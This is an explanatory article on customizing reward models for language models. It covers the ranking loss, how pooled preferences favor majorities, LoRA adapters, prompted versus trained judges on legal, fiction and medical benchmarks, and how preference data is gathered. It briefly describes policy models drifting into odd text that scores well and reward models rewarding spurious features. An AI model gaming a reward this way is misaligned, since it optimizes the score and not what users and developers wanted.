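# Customizing reward models for language models to a domain's or a person's preferences

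## What a reward model is and what it means to customize one

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to predict how people would judge that response. Developers use the scores to train a language model, called the policy model, or to pick the best of several drafts from it. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good short story, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Reward models therefore learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected.

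Most developers pool preference pairs from many annotators without recording in the training data who labeled what. The resulting scores reflect a kind of general opinion, which may not match the judgments of a law firm, a fiction magazine or a particular user. Customizing a reward model means changing it so that its scores predict the judgments of that setting or person. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* and drew several of the distinctions used below.

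### From language model to score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. Normally a final layer turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a scalar reward model, a developer removes that final layer and puts a much smaller one in its place, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the formula, here in plain notation:

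r(prompt, response) = w · h + b

Here h is the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response together, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The last token is used because, in a model that works from left to right, only its hidden state can reflect the whole text. If h has 4,096 numbers, the new layer adds 4,096 weights and one constant to a model that already has billions of weights. Training usually adjusts those existing weights too, so that the hidden state encodes the information the score depends on.

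A scalar reward model returns a single number without explanation. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original next-token layer and generates its judgment as text. Usually, the prompt contains instructions for judging, the user's question and two responses, and the model produces a short explanation followed by a verdict: the first response, the second, or a tie. Some developers use an ordinary language model without further training, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Others train a model specifically for judging. *RightDiff* (2026) treats these as separate families and uses "generative reward model" only for the trained kind. Here, the term covers both.

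The difference matters for customization because a generative reward model can take a new standard as text in its prompt, whereas a standard scalar model needs new training. But a generative model gives a verdict, and reinforcement learning, described below, needs a numerical score for each response. *RRC* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to use the probability the model assigns to the token that names the preferred response. When the model writes out its reasoning first, those probabilities often collapse and make poor scores, presumably because the reasoning has already settled the verdict.

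### The ranking loss

Scalar reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the label the annotator actually chose:

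loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The quantity in brackets is the reward margin. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the margin is 1.0, the predicted preference is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be more than four times as large.

| Reward margin | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
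| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by raising chosen scores relative to rejected ones. Each pair's contribution to the update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. That factor is 0.73 for a pair with a margin of −1.0 and about 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3.0, so most of the learning comes from pairs the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

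The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss never compares answers to different prompts. A 2.0 on a tax question and a 1.0 on a request for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. The simplest test of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, by any margin.

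### Putting the scores to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. The policy model's weights don't change, so an operator can swap one reward model for another at any time. The drawback is that the policy model has to generate N responses for every answer the user receives.

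In reinforcement learning, the policy model generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The full procedure, from human labels to adjusted policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because a policy model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model from before this training. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states that, in the ideal result, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. A small β therefore turns modest differences in score into very large differences in behavior.

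### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 70 prefer A. Write m for the margin of A over B. The average loss is

−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

As m rises from zero, the loss falls at first because 70 labels favor A. It starts to rise once a further increase in m adds more loss on the 30 contrary labels than it removes on the 70. The minimum lies where σ(m) = 0.7, which gives m = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. *A-IPO* (2025) states the general rule that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the margin equals the log-odds of the preference.

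A margin of 0.85 ranks A above B for everybody. The 30 people who prefer B get the wrong ranking on this pair and on every other pair that splits the same way. Preference accuracy is 70% over all 100 labels, but 100% for the majority and zero for the minority. More annotators from the same population, longer training or a larger model would not help, because 0.85 is already the margin that best fits the pooled labels. At an even split, the best margin is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user.

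Optimizing against the scores then exaggerates the majority's lead. If a policy model starts out equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, the margin of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.85/0.1), or roughly 4,800 with the unrounded margin. Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. If the system generates eight drafts and each is equally likely to resemble A or B, the user gets something like B only when all eight resemble B. That happens about once in 256 requests, even though 30 percent of people wanted B. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this amplification of majority views "preference collapse" in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

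Pooling people's preferences also discards how strongly each person holds them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators have different preferences and all pairs of responses are sampled equally often for training, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the alternatives. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college admissions chatbot for high school students come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on the pooled labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

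The compromise can be a response that nobody strongly prefers. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one mildly prefers medium ones. The average value across the three types is 1.33 for long summaries, 1.33 for short and 1.0 for medium. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so a pooled reward model ranks them first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled model as the utility function of a "mythical" user.

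The arithmetic so far assumes that 70 people reliably prefer A and 30 reliably prefer B. The same labels could come from 100 people who each pick A seven times in ten. In that case, 0.85 is the right margin for all of them and there is nothing to customize. Pooled labels cannot distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity. Customization requires some of this context, so whoever collects the data has to record it.

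### Domain, group and person

The context may be the setting in which a question is asked. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks which movies are the most valuable. At a film seminar, that person may expect an analysis of acting, cinematography or music, but at a business event they may prefer to hear about commercial value. The setting therefore determines which answer is better. A domain reward model is customized to a setting or field, such as law or fiction. This is the easiest kind of customization, because whoever deploys a legal research tool, for example, already knows that its users are doing legal research, and one model can serve them all.

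Preferences differ between groups along lines of culture, education, religion or politics. Using a group's preferences in place of a person's lets members pool their data. Halpern and colleagues object that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. More narrowly defined groups match their members better but have less data each. A group reward model also repeats the pooling problem on a smaller scale, because if 70% of the group prefers A, the other 30% are no better off than before.

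People in the same domain can have different preferences. One lawyer may want a two-line answer while another wants the full reasoning. A personalized reward model gives scores that depend on the user, so it needs some representation of that user as an input, such as personal weights on scoring functions that all users share. Both lawyers also want what lawyers in general want, so a system may need to handle domain and person together.

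General preferences are those that most people are assumed to share, such as for helpful and harmless answers. Cheng and colleagues contrast them with customized preferences, which belong to a subgroup or a particular scenario and may contradict what others want. The contradiction can be deliberate. A fiction editor may prefer a villain whose threats are frightening, while annotators who label for harmlessness would prefer a milder scene. A reward model for fiction should score the frightening scene higher, but it should not, as a side effect, start to favor working instructions for a bomb because a character recites them. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting a model to each user risks creating echo chambers. These concerns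 are not reasons to ignore a lawyer's taste in memos, but they do limit which general preferences a developer should allow customization to override.

### Scarce data and the low-rank adapter

Customizing a reward model is difficult mainly because customized data are scarce and training on them can erase general preferences. Customized pairs have to come from the domain or the person in question, while general pairs can come from almost anyone, on almost any topic. Experts are expensive, and individuals soon tire of comparing answers. Lee and colleagues report that each user in PRISM, a dataset that researchers use to study personalization, has 5.7 conversations on average.

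Customizing a reward model can erase general preferences it has already learned. When a developer continues training on customized pairs alone, the ranking loss does not include general pairs. The same weights score both kinds, so an update that widens the margin between two legal memos may also shift the margin between a safe answer and a dangerous one, and nothing in the training corrects that shift. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that narrow preference training shrinks the separation between sound and harmful answers inside a reward model, whatever the training pairs contain. Because customized data is scarce, Cheng and colleagues trained in stages, with general preferences first and customized ones last, and then looked for ways to limit the forgetting.

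Many customized models start from a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. Let W be one of them, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that an input x produces

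Wx + BAx

The rank r is small, often in single digits. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used as their main example, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix has about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins and changes only as it trains on the new data.

Storage is the most obvious gain. Hu and colleagues report that a full copy of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes and an adapter takes 35 megabytes, so a hundred customized versions take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. This makes it feasible to keep one general reward model with a separate adapter for each domain or even each person. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) goes further by having all users share the matrix B, so that only the other matrix is personal. Sharing B lets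 people with little data draw on patterns in other users' data.

An adapter also makes customization reversible, because removing BA restores the general reward model. But while the adapter is in place, W + BA produces the scores. A low rank limits the form of the change but does not determine which preferences it alters, so a model whose adapter was trained only on a domain's pairs can rank a harmful answer first.

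## Deciding whether to train a reward model or prompt a general one

With adapters, customized reward models take up little storage, but someone still has to collect preference pairs and train on them. A developer can skip both steps by describing the domain's standards in a prompt and having a strong general model judge the responses. The better choice depends mostly on how much of the domain's preferences can be put into words and on which models the developer is allowed to use.

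### The options in order of cost

Prompting a general model is the cheapest option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the high price of preference data pushed researchers toward prompted judges, and it reprints an influential judging prompt. The prompt instructs the model to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to disregard their order and length. A law firm or a fiction magazine would replace those qualities with its own and would need preference pairs only for testing.

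For somewhat more money, an expert can give the judge a reference answer (a correct or exemplary answer to the same prompt) or a set of criteria, often called a rubric. A reference answer can be reused for every response to its prompt but not for new prompts, so reference answers suit a fixed set of training or test prompts better than live requests.

Training a domain reward model takes the most effort at the start. The developer usually needs thousands of preference pairs, computing time and someone to maintain the model. Once trained, the model needs little compute for each score, and the developer controls it.

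### How judges compare on legal answers

Law has an unusually direct comparison of these options. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, tested general and specially trained judges on 1,331 preference pairs from Chinese legal tasks. (Franzone and colleagues have a legal benchmark of the same name, with labels from language models alone.) The pairs cover five levels of skill:

| Level | Example task | Pairs | Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained |
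|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reciting a statute | 306 | 91.83% | 77.12% |
| Understanding | Extracting a timeline of events | 228 | 81.36% | 70.61% |
| Analysis | Identifying the disputed issues | 377 | 87.00% | 84.08% |
| Decision | Predicting a prison sentence | 296 | 87.50% | 79.73% |
| Writing | Drafting an indictment | 124 | 82.66% | 72.58% |
| All | | 1,331 | 86.85% | 78.14% |

To build the pairs, Huang and colleagues took queries with reference answers from exams, existing benchmarks and their own legal data, and collected responses from about 30 language models. Legal annotators used each query's reference answer to write grading criteria. Simple rules scored the responses on three tasks. In sentence prediction, for instance, a response lost one point out of 100 for each month its sentence differed from the reference. A Gemini model graded responses on the other tasks against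 the criteria. The chosen response in each pair had to score at least 10% above the rejected one and rank in the top half. Five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking the pairs, and Huang and colleagues kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic label.

In a double-blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other about 84% of the time, excluding ties. The best judge scores slightly above that, so differences of a point or two at the top of the ranking mean little.

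General models ranked highest, with Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.01%, GPT-5.5 at 83.66% and Gemini 3 Flash at 82.95%. The best specially trained judges, one generative and one scalar, both scored about 78%. Stronger general models have come out since, so the gap is probably wider now.

However, the ranking compares large models with small ones. The trained judges have at most 8 billion parameters, and their developers did not train them for law. At equal size, training usually helped a little. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.14%, compared with 75.69% for its base model, Qwen3-8B. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, a generative reward model, scored 68.22%, compared with 65.78% for its base model.

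A language model specialized in law can still judge writing poorly. LegalOne-8B, one such model, scored 54.84% on the writing pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing and far below Qwen3-8B's 70.56%. It did better on the knowledge pairs, where it scored 83.50% and Qwen3-8B scored 76.47%.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether judges that score higher on the preference pairs select better answers in use. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four responses to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and each of ten judges picked the best response to each question. Without selection, the responses averaged 51.02 points. Selection by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average to 54.29 and by Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to 52.38, while an older Skywork model lowered it slightly, to 50.94. The ten judges ranked in almost the same order as on the preference pairs (a rank correlation of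 0.98). The gains are small and 100 questions are few, but the results don't suggest that the pairs test the wrong skill.

### Reference answers and written criteria

Reference answers helped every model that Huang and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.85% to 91.81%, GPT-5.2 from 80.54% to 88.73%, and Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, from 77.84% to 86.14%. With a reference answer, Qwen3-14B nearly matched the best judge without one. Part of this gain comes from the labels, which were based on criteria that drew on the same reference answers. The gain also varied by task. With references, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 96.11% on decision tasks such as predicting court sentences. But on legal drafting, where a good indictment can differ a great deal from the reference, GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 did worse with a reference than without.

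A judge can write its own criteria first, without an expert. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which the judge reads only the user's prompt, sketches what a strong answer would cover, writes four to seven checkable questions, and then compares the two responses against them. On the legal pairs, Huang and colleagues found that a similar two-step method changed most scores by about a point in either direction and cut Kimi K2.5's from 80.65% to 71.83%. They suspect that the criteria were too generic, covering clarity and completeness where a lawyer would check whether the answer names the correct deadline. *RubricBench* (2026) reports the same weakness more broadly. Judges did worse with their own criteria than with human-written ones, and extra computation at judging time did not close the gap.

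### What training added

Huang and colleagues then trained their own legal reward models. They sampled six responses per query from two models and had GPT-5.2 score each response against a reference answer. They paired the highest-scoring response, labeled as chosen, with the lowest-scoring one, labeled as rejected. This gave about 39,000 pairs, 33,000 from exam material and 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing legal training set. They trained the scalar models with the ranking loss and the generative models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matched the label.

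| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 75.69% | 65.78% |
| Prompted with reference answers | 82.26% | 71.11% |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.44% | 73.03% |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 72.95% | 72.58% |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.15% | 63.82% |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 78.96% | 70.81% |

They advise using a strong general model with good prompting instead of training a reward model. The Qwen3-8B results support this advice. Training Qwen3-8B as a scalar reward model made it worse, and training it as a generative one added about three points, while giving it reference answers without training added more than six. The best trained version was still eight points behind Claude Opus 4.7 without references.

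The results for Qwen2.5-7B, an older and weaker model, contradict the advice. Scalar training on all the pairs raised its score by almost seven points. With only 6,000 pairs it reached 73.03%, higher than the same model prompted with reference answers, and the trained model doesn't need a reference answer to score a response. With the full data, both scalar models ended up near 73%, although Qwen3-8B had started ten points higher. This suggests that the training pairs determined the final score, so training helped the weaker model but hurt the stronger one. Losing the ability to reason before scoring doesn't obviously explain Qwen3-8B's drop, because it scored 76.60% as a prompted judge even with extended reasoning turned off.

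The training data may also have been a poor match. Most of the pairs came from exams, while the benchmark includes many practical tasks such as checking documents and drafting pleadings. The labels all came from another language model. Labels from a firm's own lawyers might work better, but they would be expensive. The 560 hours of checking come to about 25 minutes for each pair that Huang and colleagues kept. At that rate, 6,000 pairs would take roughly 2,500 hours.

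### How much of a preference fits into words

A prompt can convey only standards that someone can state. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preferences such standards capture. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments, divided into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The judgments are choices people had already made, such as a conference accepting a paper, an editor putting a story on the homepage or Reddit users voting for a joke, rather than comparisons requested from raters.

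For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors of those choices. The first uses only programs, which can check whether code passes its tests or how a story is divided into paragraphs. The second adds written criteria that a language model scores, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds". They found these criteria with several algorithms, some of which show a language model labeled examples and ask it what distinguishes the preferred texts. The third, the full model, is Llama 3.1 8B trained on the texts themselves, with or without the criterion scores. They also tried to remove the influence of features such as length or topic that predict a choice without making the text better.

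They measured each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Chance is 0.5. The share of predictable preference that written standards capture is

share in words = (AUC with programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on Reddit stories, programs reach 0.609, programs with criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share in words is therefore 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, and the other 43% has to come from examples. The same calculation gives these figures for other tasks:

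| Choice to predict | Programs alone | Programs and criteria | Only from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on a story | 37% | 57% | 43% |
| Citations of a paper | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| Votes on a mathematics answer | 40% | 74% | 26% |
| Upvotes on a joke | 52% | 85% | 15% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 53% | 86% | 14% |
| Whether a US agency responds to a public comment | 64% | 88% | 12% |

For whole fields, Spangher and colleagues estimate that written criteria capture at least 85% of what a full model can predict about preferences in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humor, fiction and peer review. The figure for law is consistent with the legal results above, where prompting did well. Expert selections were the easiest to put into words and crowd votes the hardest. In fiction, written criteria captured everything the full model could predict about editors'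 best-of lists.

The missing share matters in practice. When the full model and the criteria picked different stories for the same prompt, the full model's pick was the readers' favorite about one and a half times as often as the criteria's. For paper citations, the ratio was more than four to one.

These shares are better treated as estimates of what current methods miss than as limits on what language can express. Across 13 tasks, the part that only examples could teach averaged 38% when Spangher and colleagues used their own criteria. It fell to 21% after they added criteria from other published methods and an allowance for criteria nobody had found yet. No experts in the fields wrote criteria for the study. Upvotes are also an imperfect record of taste, because the time and order of posting alone predicted story votes better than the full model (0.829 against 0.792). Among stories posted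 at a similar point in the order, the full model's lead over the criteria shrank by about 30%.

In another test, Spangher and colleagues had a language model write a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes, then trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. It kept 77% of the lead that a model trained on the full text had over the criteria. This result changes what "only from examples" means. A few sentences can convey most of what matters about a particular story, but it is harder to write a general rule for which descriptions readers will like, and a trained model learns that from the votes.

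This study used labeled data to produce both the criteria and the weights for combining them. A developer who writes a single prompt has neither. When Spangher and colleagues simply asked a general model, Gemma 4 31B, to predict the outcome, it scored 0.607 on stories, compared with 0.792 for the full model. On jokes it came close, scoring 0.724 compared with 0.747.

### Judging creative writing

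Direct comparisons in fiction mostly favor training. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, with upvotes as labels. After training on 43,827 pairs, the best scalar and generative models matched readers' preferences 78% of the time. Among prompted judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, while small open models reached 56% to 60%. Training a generative model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, but on the legal pairs, extended reasoning usually helped slightly.

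*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to pick the best of four stories, so guessing would score 25%. Training on about 100,000 pairs raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0%, while the best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. Reward models trained on general preferences did much worse, with most below 35%. Qwen3-8B gained little from legal training, so the domain and the training data evidently matter as much as the base model. However, language models helped label both the training pairs and the test, so some of the trained model's advantage may come from labeling patterns the two share.

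General judges do badly when a story's only advantage is its style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for correctness and length. Prompted judges averaged 53.9% and general scalar reward models 52.7%, barely above chance. One generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English without training on these pairs, but two related models scored only 56.8% and 62.5%. Apparently the same model scored only 68.22% on the legal pairs, so success in one domain is weak evidence of success in another. Scores also vary widely within creative writing, where one scalar model ranged from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on role-playing.

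The prompted judges in these three comparisons are all from 2025 or earlier. On the legal pairs, GPT-4o scored 12 points below Claude Opus 4.7, and a similar improvement in judging fiction would eliminate the trained models' lead. That may not happen, since Spangher and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would raise the AUC of their written criteria by at most 0.031, far less than the gap on stories. But they made that estimate for separate criteria, so a stronger model that judges the whole story at once might still do better.

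The choice also depends on how well the reward works in training and how easy it is to set up, not just on its accuracy on pairs. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning generally produced better writing when the reward came from a language-model judge than from a trained reward model. The judge, which gave each response only a 0 or a 1, was also simpler to set up.

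How well a prompted judge works depends on the prompt's wording and the judge's ability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-trained judges passed a basic competence check when the prompt asked which story was better but failed when it asked which was more creative. Some defaulted to one answer position when the text was scrambled. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that weak judges could not distinguish expert human writing from a model's in any of three domains. A developer who plans to save money by giving good criteria to a small judge should check that it can apply them.

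### Choosing an option for a domain

When the volume is high, the cost per score can decide the choice. Suppose a system picks the best of eight drafts. A scalar reward model reads each draft once and outputs eight numbers. A prompted judge that compares drafts in a knockout needs seven comparisons, or 14 if it sees each pair in both orders. For each comparison, it reads the instructions and two drafts, then writes an explanation. Reinforcement learning on 100,000 prompts with eight responses each takes 800,000 scores. If labels and training cost $60,000 and the trained model saves one cent per score, training pays for itself after six million scores.

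Privacy limits which models a developer can use. A law firm may be unable to send client documents to an outside company, which rules out the strongest hosted judges. Privacy alone is no reason to train a reward model, because the firm can run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the large open-weight model Qwen3-235B reached 81.52% with prompting alone. Training becomes more attractive when the firm's hardware can only run a small model that judges poorly, as Qwen2.5-7B did.

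| Fact about the domain | Option it favors |
|---|---|
| Experts can explain their choices, and a strong general model is available | Prompting alone |
| Questions have definite answers, and the prompts are known in advance | Prompting with reference answers |
| Each kind of task has its own rules, which experts can write down | Prompting with expert-written criteria |
| The preference shows up in crowd votes, and thousands of past choices exist | Training |
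| Text must stay on local machines that can run only a weak model | Training, if reference answers are not enough |
| The system needs millions of scores | Training a scalar model |
| Tastes or rules change quickly | Prompting |

A developer can work through the options from the cheapest up:

1. Collect two or three hundred pairs labeled by the people whose judgment matters, and set them aside for testing. That is enough to reveal a ten-point difference between judges, though not a two-point one.
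2. Test the strongest general model that the budget and privacy rules allow, with the domain's standards in the prompt and each pair in both orders. If it agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other, there is little reason to go further.
3. Add reference answers or expert-written criteria where the prompts allow it, and test again. Criteria that the judge writes for itself are worth a quick trial but not much hope.
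4. Train if the judge still falls short and several thousand relevant pairs are available, or if prompting costs too much per score. Try both a scalar and a generative model, and compare each with its own base model under the best prompt. With less data, written criteria may do just as well. On two tasks where Spangher and colleagues cut the training data to an eighth, the full model had no clear advantage over them.
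5. Repeat the test as new data comes in. When Spangher and colleagues trained on older texts and tested on newer ones, the trained model lost noticeable accuracy on two of five tasks, predicting joke upvotes and which press releases the news media would pick up. On the press releases it fell below the written criteria.

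## Collecting preference data for a domain

In some domains, past choices by editors, juries or voters can serve as preference pairs. Elsewhere, developers have to make the pairs by producing two responses to each prompt and finding someone to choose between them. Mistakes at either step are hard to detect afterward. The ranking loss trains the reward model to use any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones, including features the judges never considered. If the test pairs have the same flaws as the training pairs, preference accuracy will still look high.

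### Who judges the responses

Domain experts, users, paid crowdworkers and language models can all judge responses, but their ratings can differ a great deal. SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, includes ratings of the same summaries by experts and crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared both sets with the scores of one language-model judge. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is no relationship. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. The experts' ratings mostly separated good summarizing systems from bad ones, while the crowd's depended mainly on which article was being summarized. Variation between articles is useless for training a reward model, because the ranking loss only compares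 responses to the same prompt.

In contrast, *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that three language-model judges agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts' on MultiPref, a set of preference pairs that both groups labeled. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's labels can replace an expert's or a crowdworker's without checking some pairs from the domain.

Users are cheaper than experts and have direct experience of the product, but the results depend on who votes and what they ask. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Voters favored clear, accurate, thorough and concise answers, partly because many of their questions were technical. Engineering and technology made up 27% of the data and business 6%. The meaning of "concise" varied by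 topic, and in computer science it often meant short code. When nobody in a community votes, *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) uses the community's implicit acceptance of a response as the preference signal.

Language models are the cheapest judges, and the usual evidence for using them is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, though that depends on which people are chosen. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) had volunteers compare answers to questions from AskEngineers, an online forum. The volunteers agreed with each other 69.3% of the time on average, and the model agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 78% of the time. But the volunteers weren't required to know any engineering, so the result is weak evidence of what an engineer would prefer.

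Raw agreement also includes luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each chose at random but gave each verdict as often as they actually did. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched their majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. These imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, so Gemini's agreement exceeded chance by much less.

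Polling several models doesn't reliably help. In the same study, the majority vote of three models matched the experts 69.2% of the time, less than the best single model. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising inside chatbot answers, found that a vote among eight untrained judges was less accurate than one Qwen3-8B judge trained on human preferences. The eight tended to make related mistakes, so each extra vote added little information. Small technical choices can also change a judge's verdicts. In one test, *Whose Gold?* changed only the format in which a judge reported its verdict, and the judge gave the same verdict on 47.2% of 500 items. Of the changed verdicts, 146 moved from response A to response B and three from B to A.

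### What expert annotation involves

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used clinicians to help build *Med-RewardBench*, a set of 1,026 test cases that each contain a medical image, a question and two responses. They started from five public datasets and kept the questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Clinicians then removed or repaired questions that were ambiguous, irrelevant or too simple. Twelve models answered each remaining question, and the researchers picked two of the answers at random to be the responses in the test case.

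Three general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience compared the answers. They picked the better one separately on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Their written instructions defined each term with a medical example. For example, a recommendation of an immediate scan for a suspected lung nodule counts as accurate only if it fits clinical guidelines. The instructions also required them to ignore length and writing style. Separate judgments are useful because one answer may be more accurate and the other more complete, and a single label would not show that the physician had to weigh accuracy against completeness.

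The evidence that the physicians agreed is weaker than it sounds. Ding and colleagues report that at least two physicians agreed on every answer they checked, but this is always true when three people choose between two options. Unanimity would be more informative, since three people guessing would all agree only a quarter of the time. They also report complete consensus on most dimensions, but they measured it on 84 cases drawn from those the physicians had found uncertain, and so much consensus is odd for uncertain cases. A random sample of all the cases, with kappa for each dimension, would have been easier to interpret.

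Experts' time is expensive, so developers usually save it for the test set. A reasonable compromise is to have experts label the test pairs and a few hundred training pairs, and to use a model for the remaining training pairs only if its labels agree with the experts'.

### Where the two responses come from

The most direct source of responses to compare is the policy model that the reward model will score, because its drafts contain the mistakes the reward model needs to catch. NVIDIA's developer guide *Generate Preference Data for DPO* describes a simple way to collect them. For each prompt, a model writes one response at high temperature (a setting that makes its word choices more random) and one at low temperature, and another model call picks the better one. If the low-temperature response wins most of the time, a reward model can learn to favor predictable text.

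Responses drawn from several models contain more varied mistakes. The safest design allows any model's response to be either the chosen or the rejected one, as in Ding and colleagues' test set. For their training set, however, they labeled responses from a 72-billion-parameter model as chosen and those from a 2-billion-parameter model as rejected, without asking a physician. Training on pairs from 10,000 questions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's agreement with the physicians from 52.16% to 54.91%, a gain that could be chance. A larger model usually writes better answers, but a reward model can learn to tell the two models' responses apart without learning what makes an answer medically sound.

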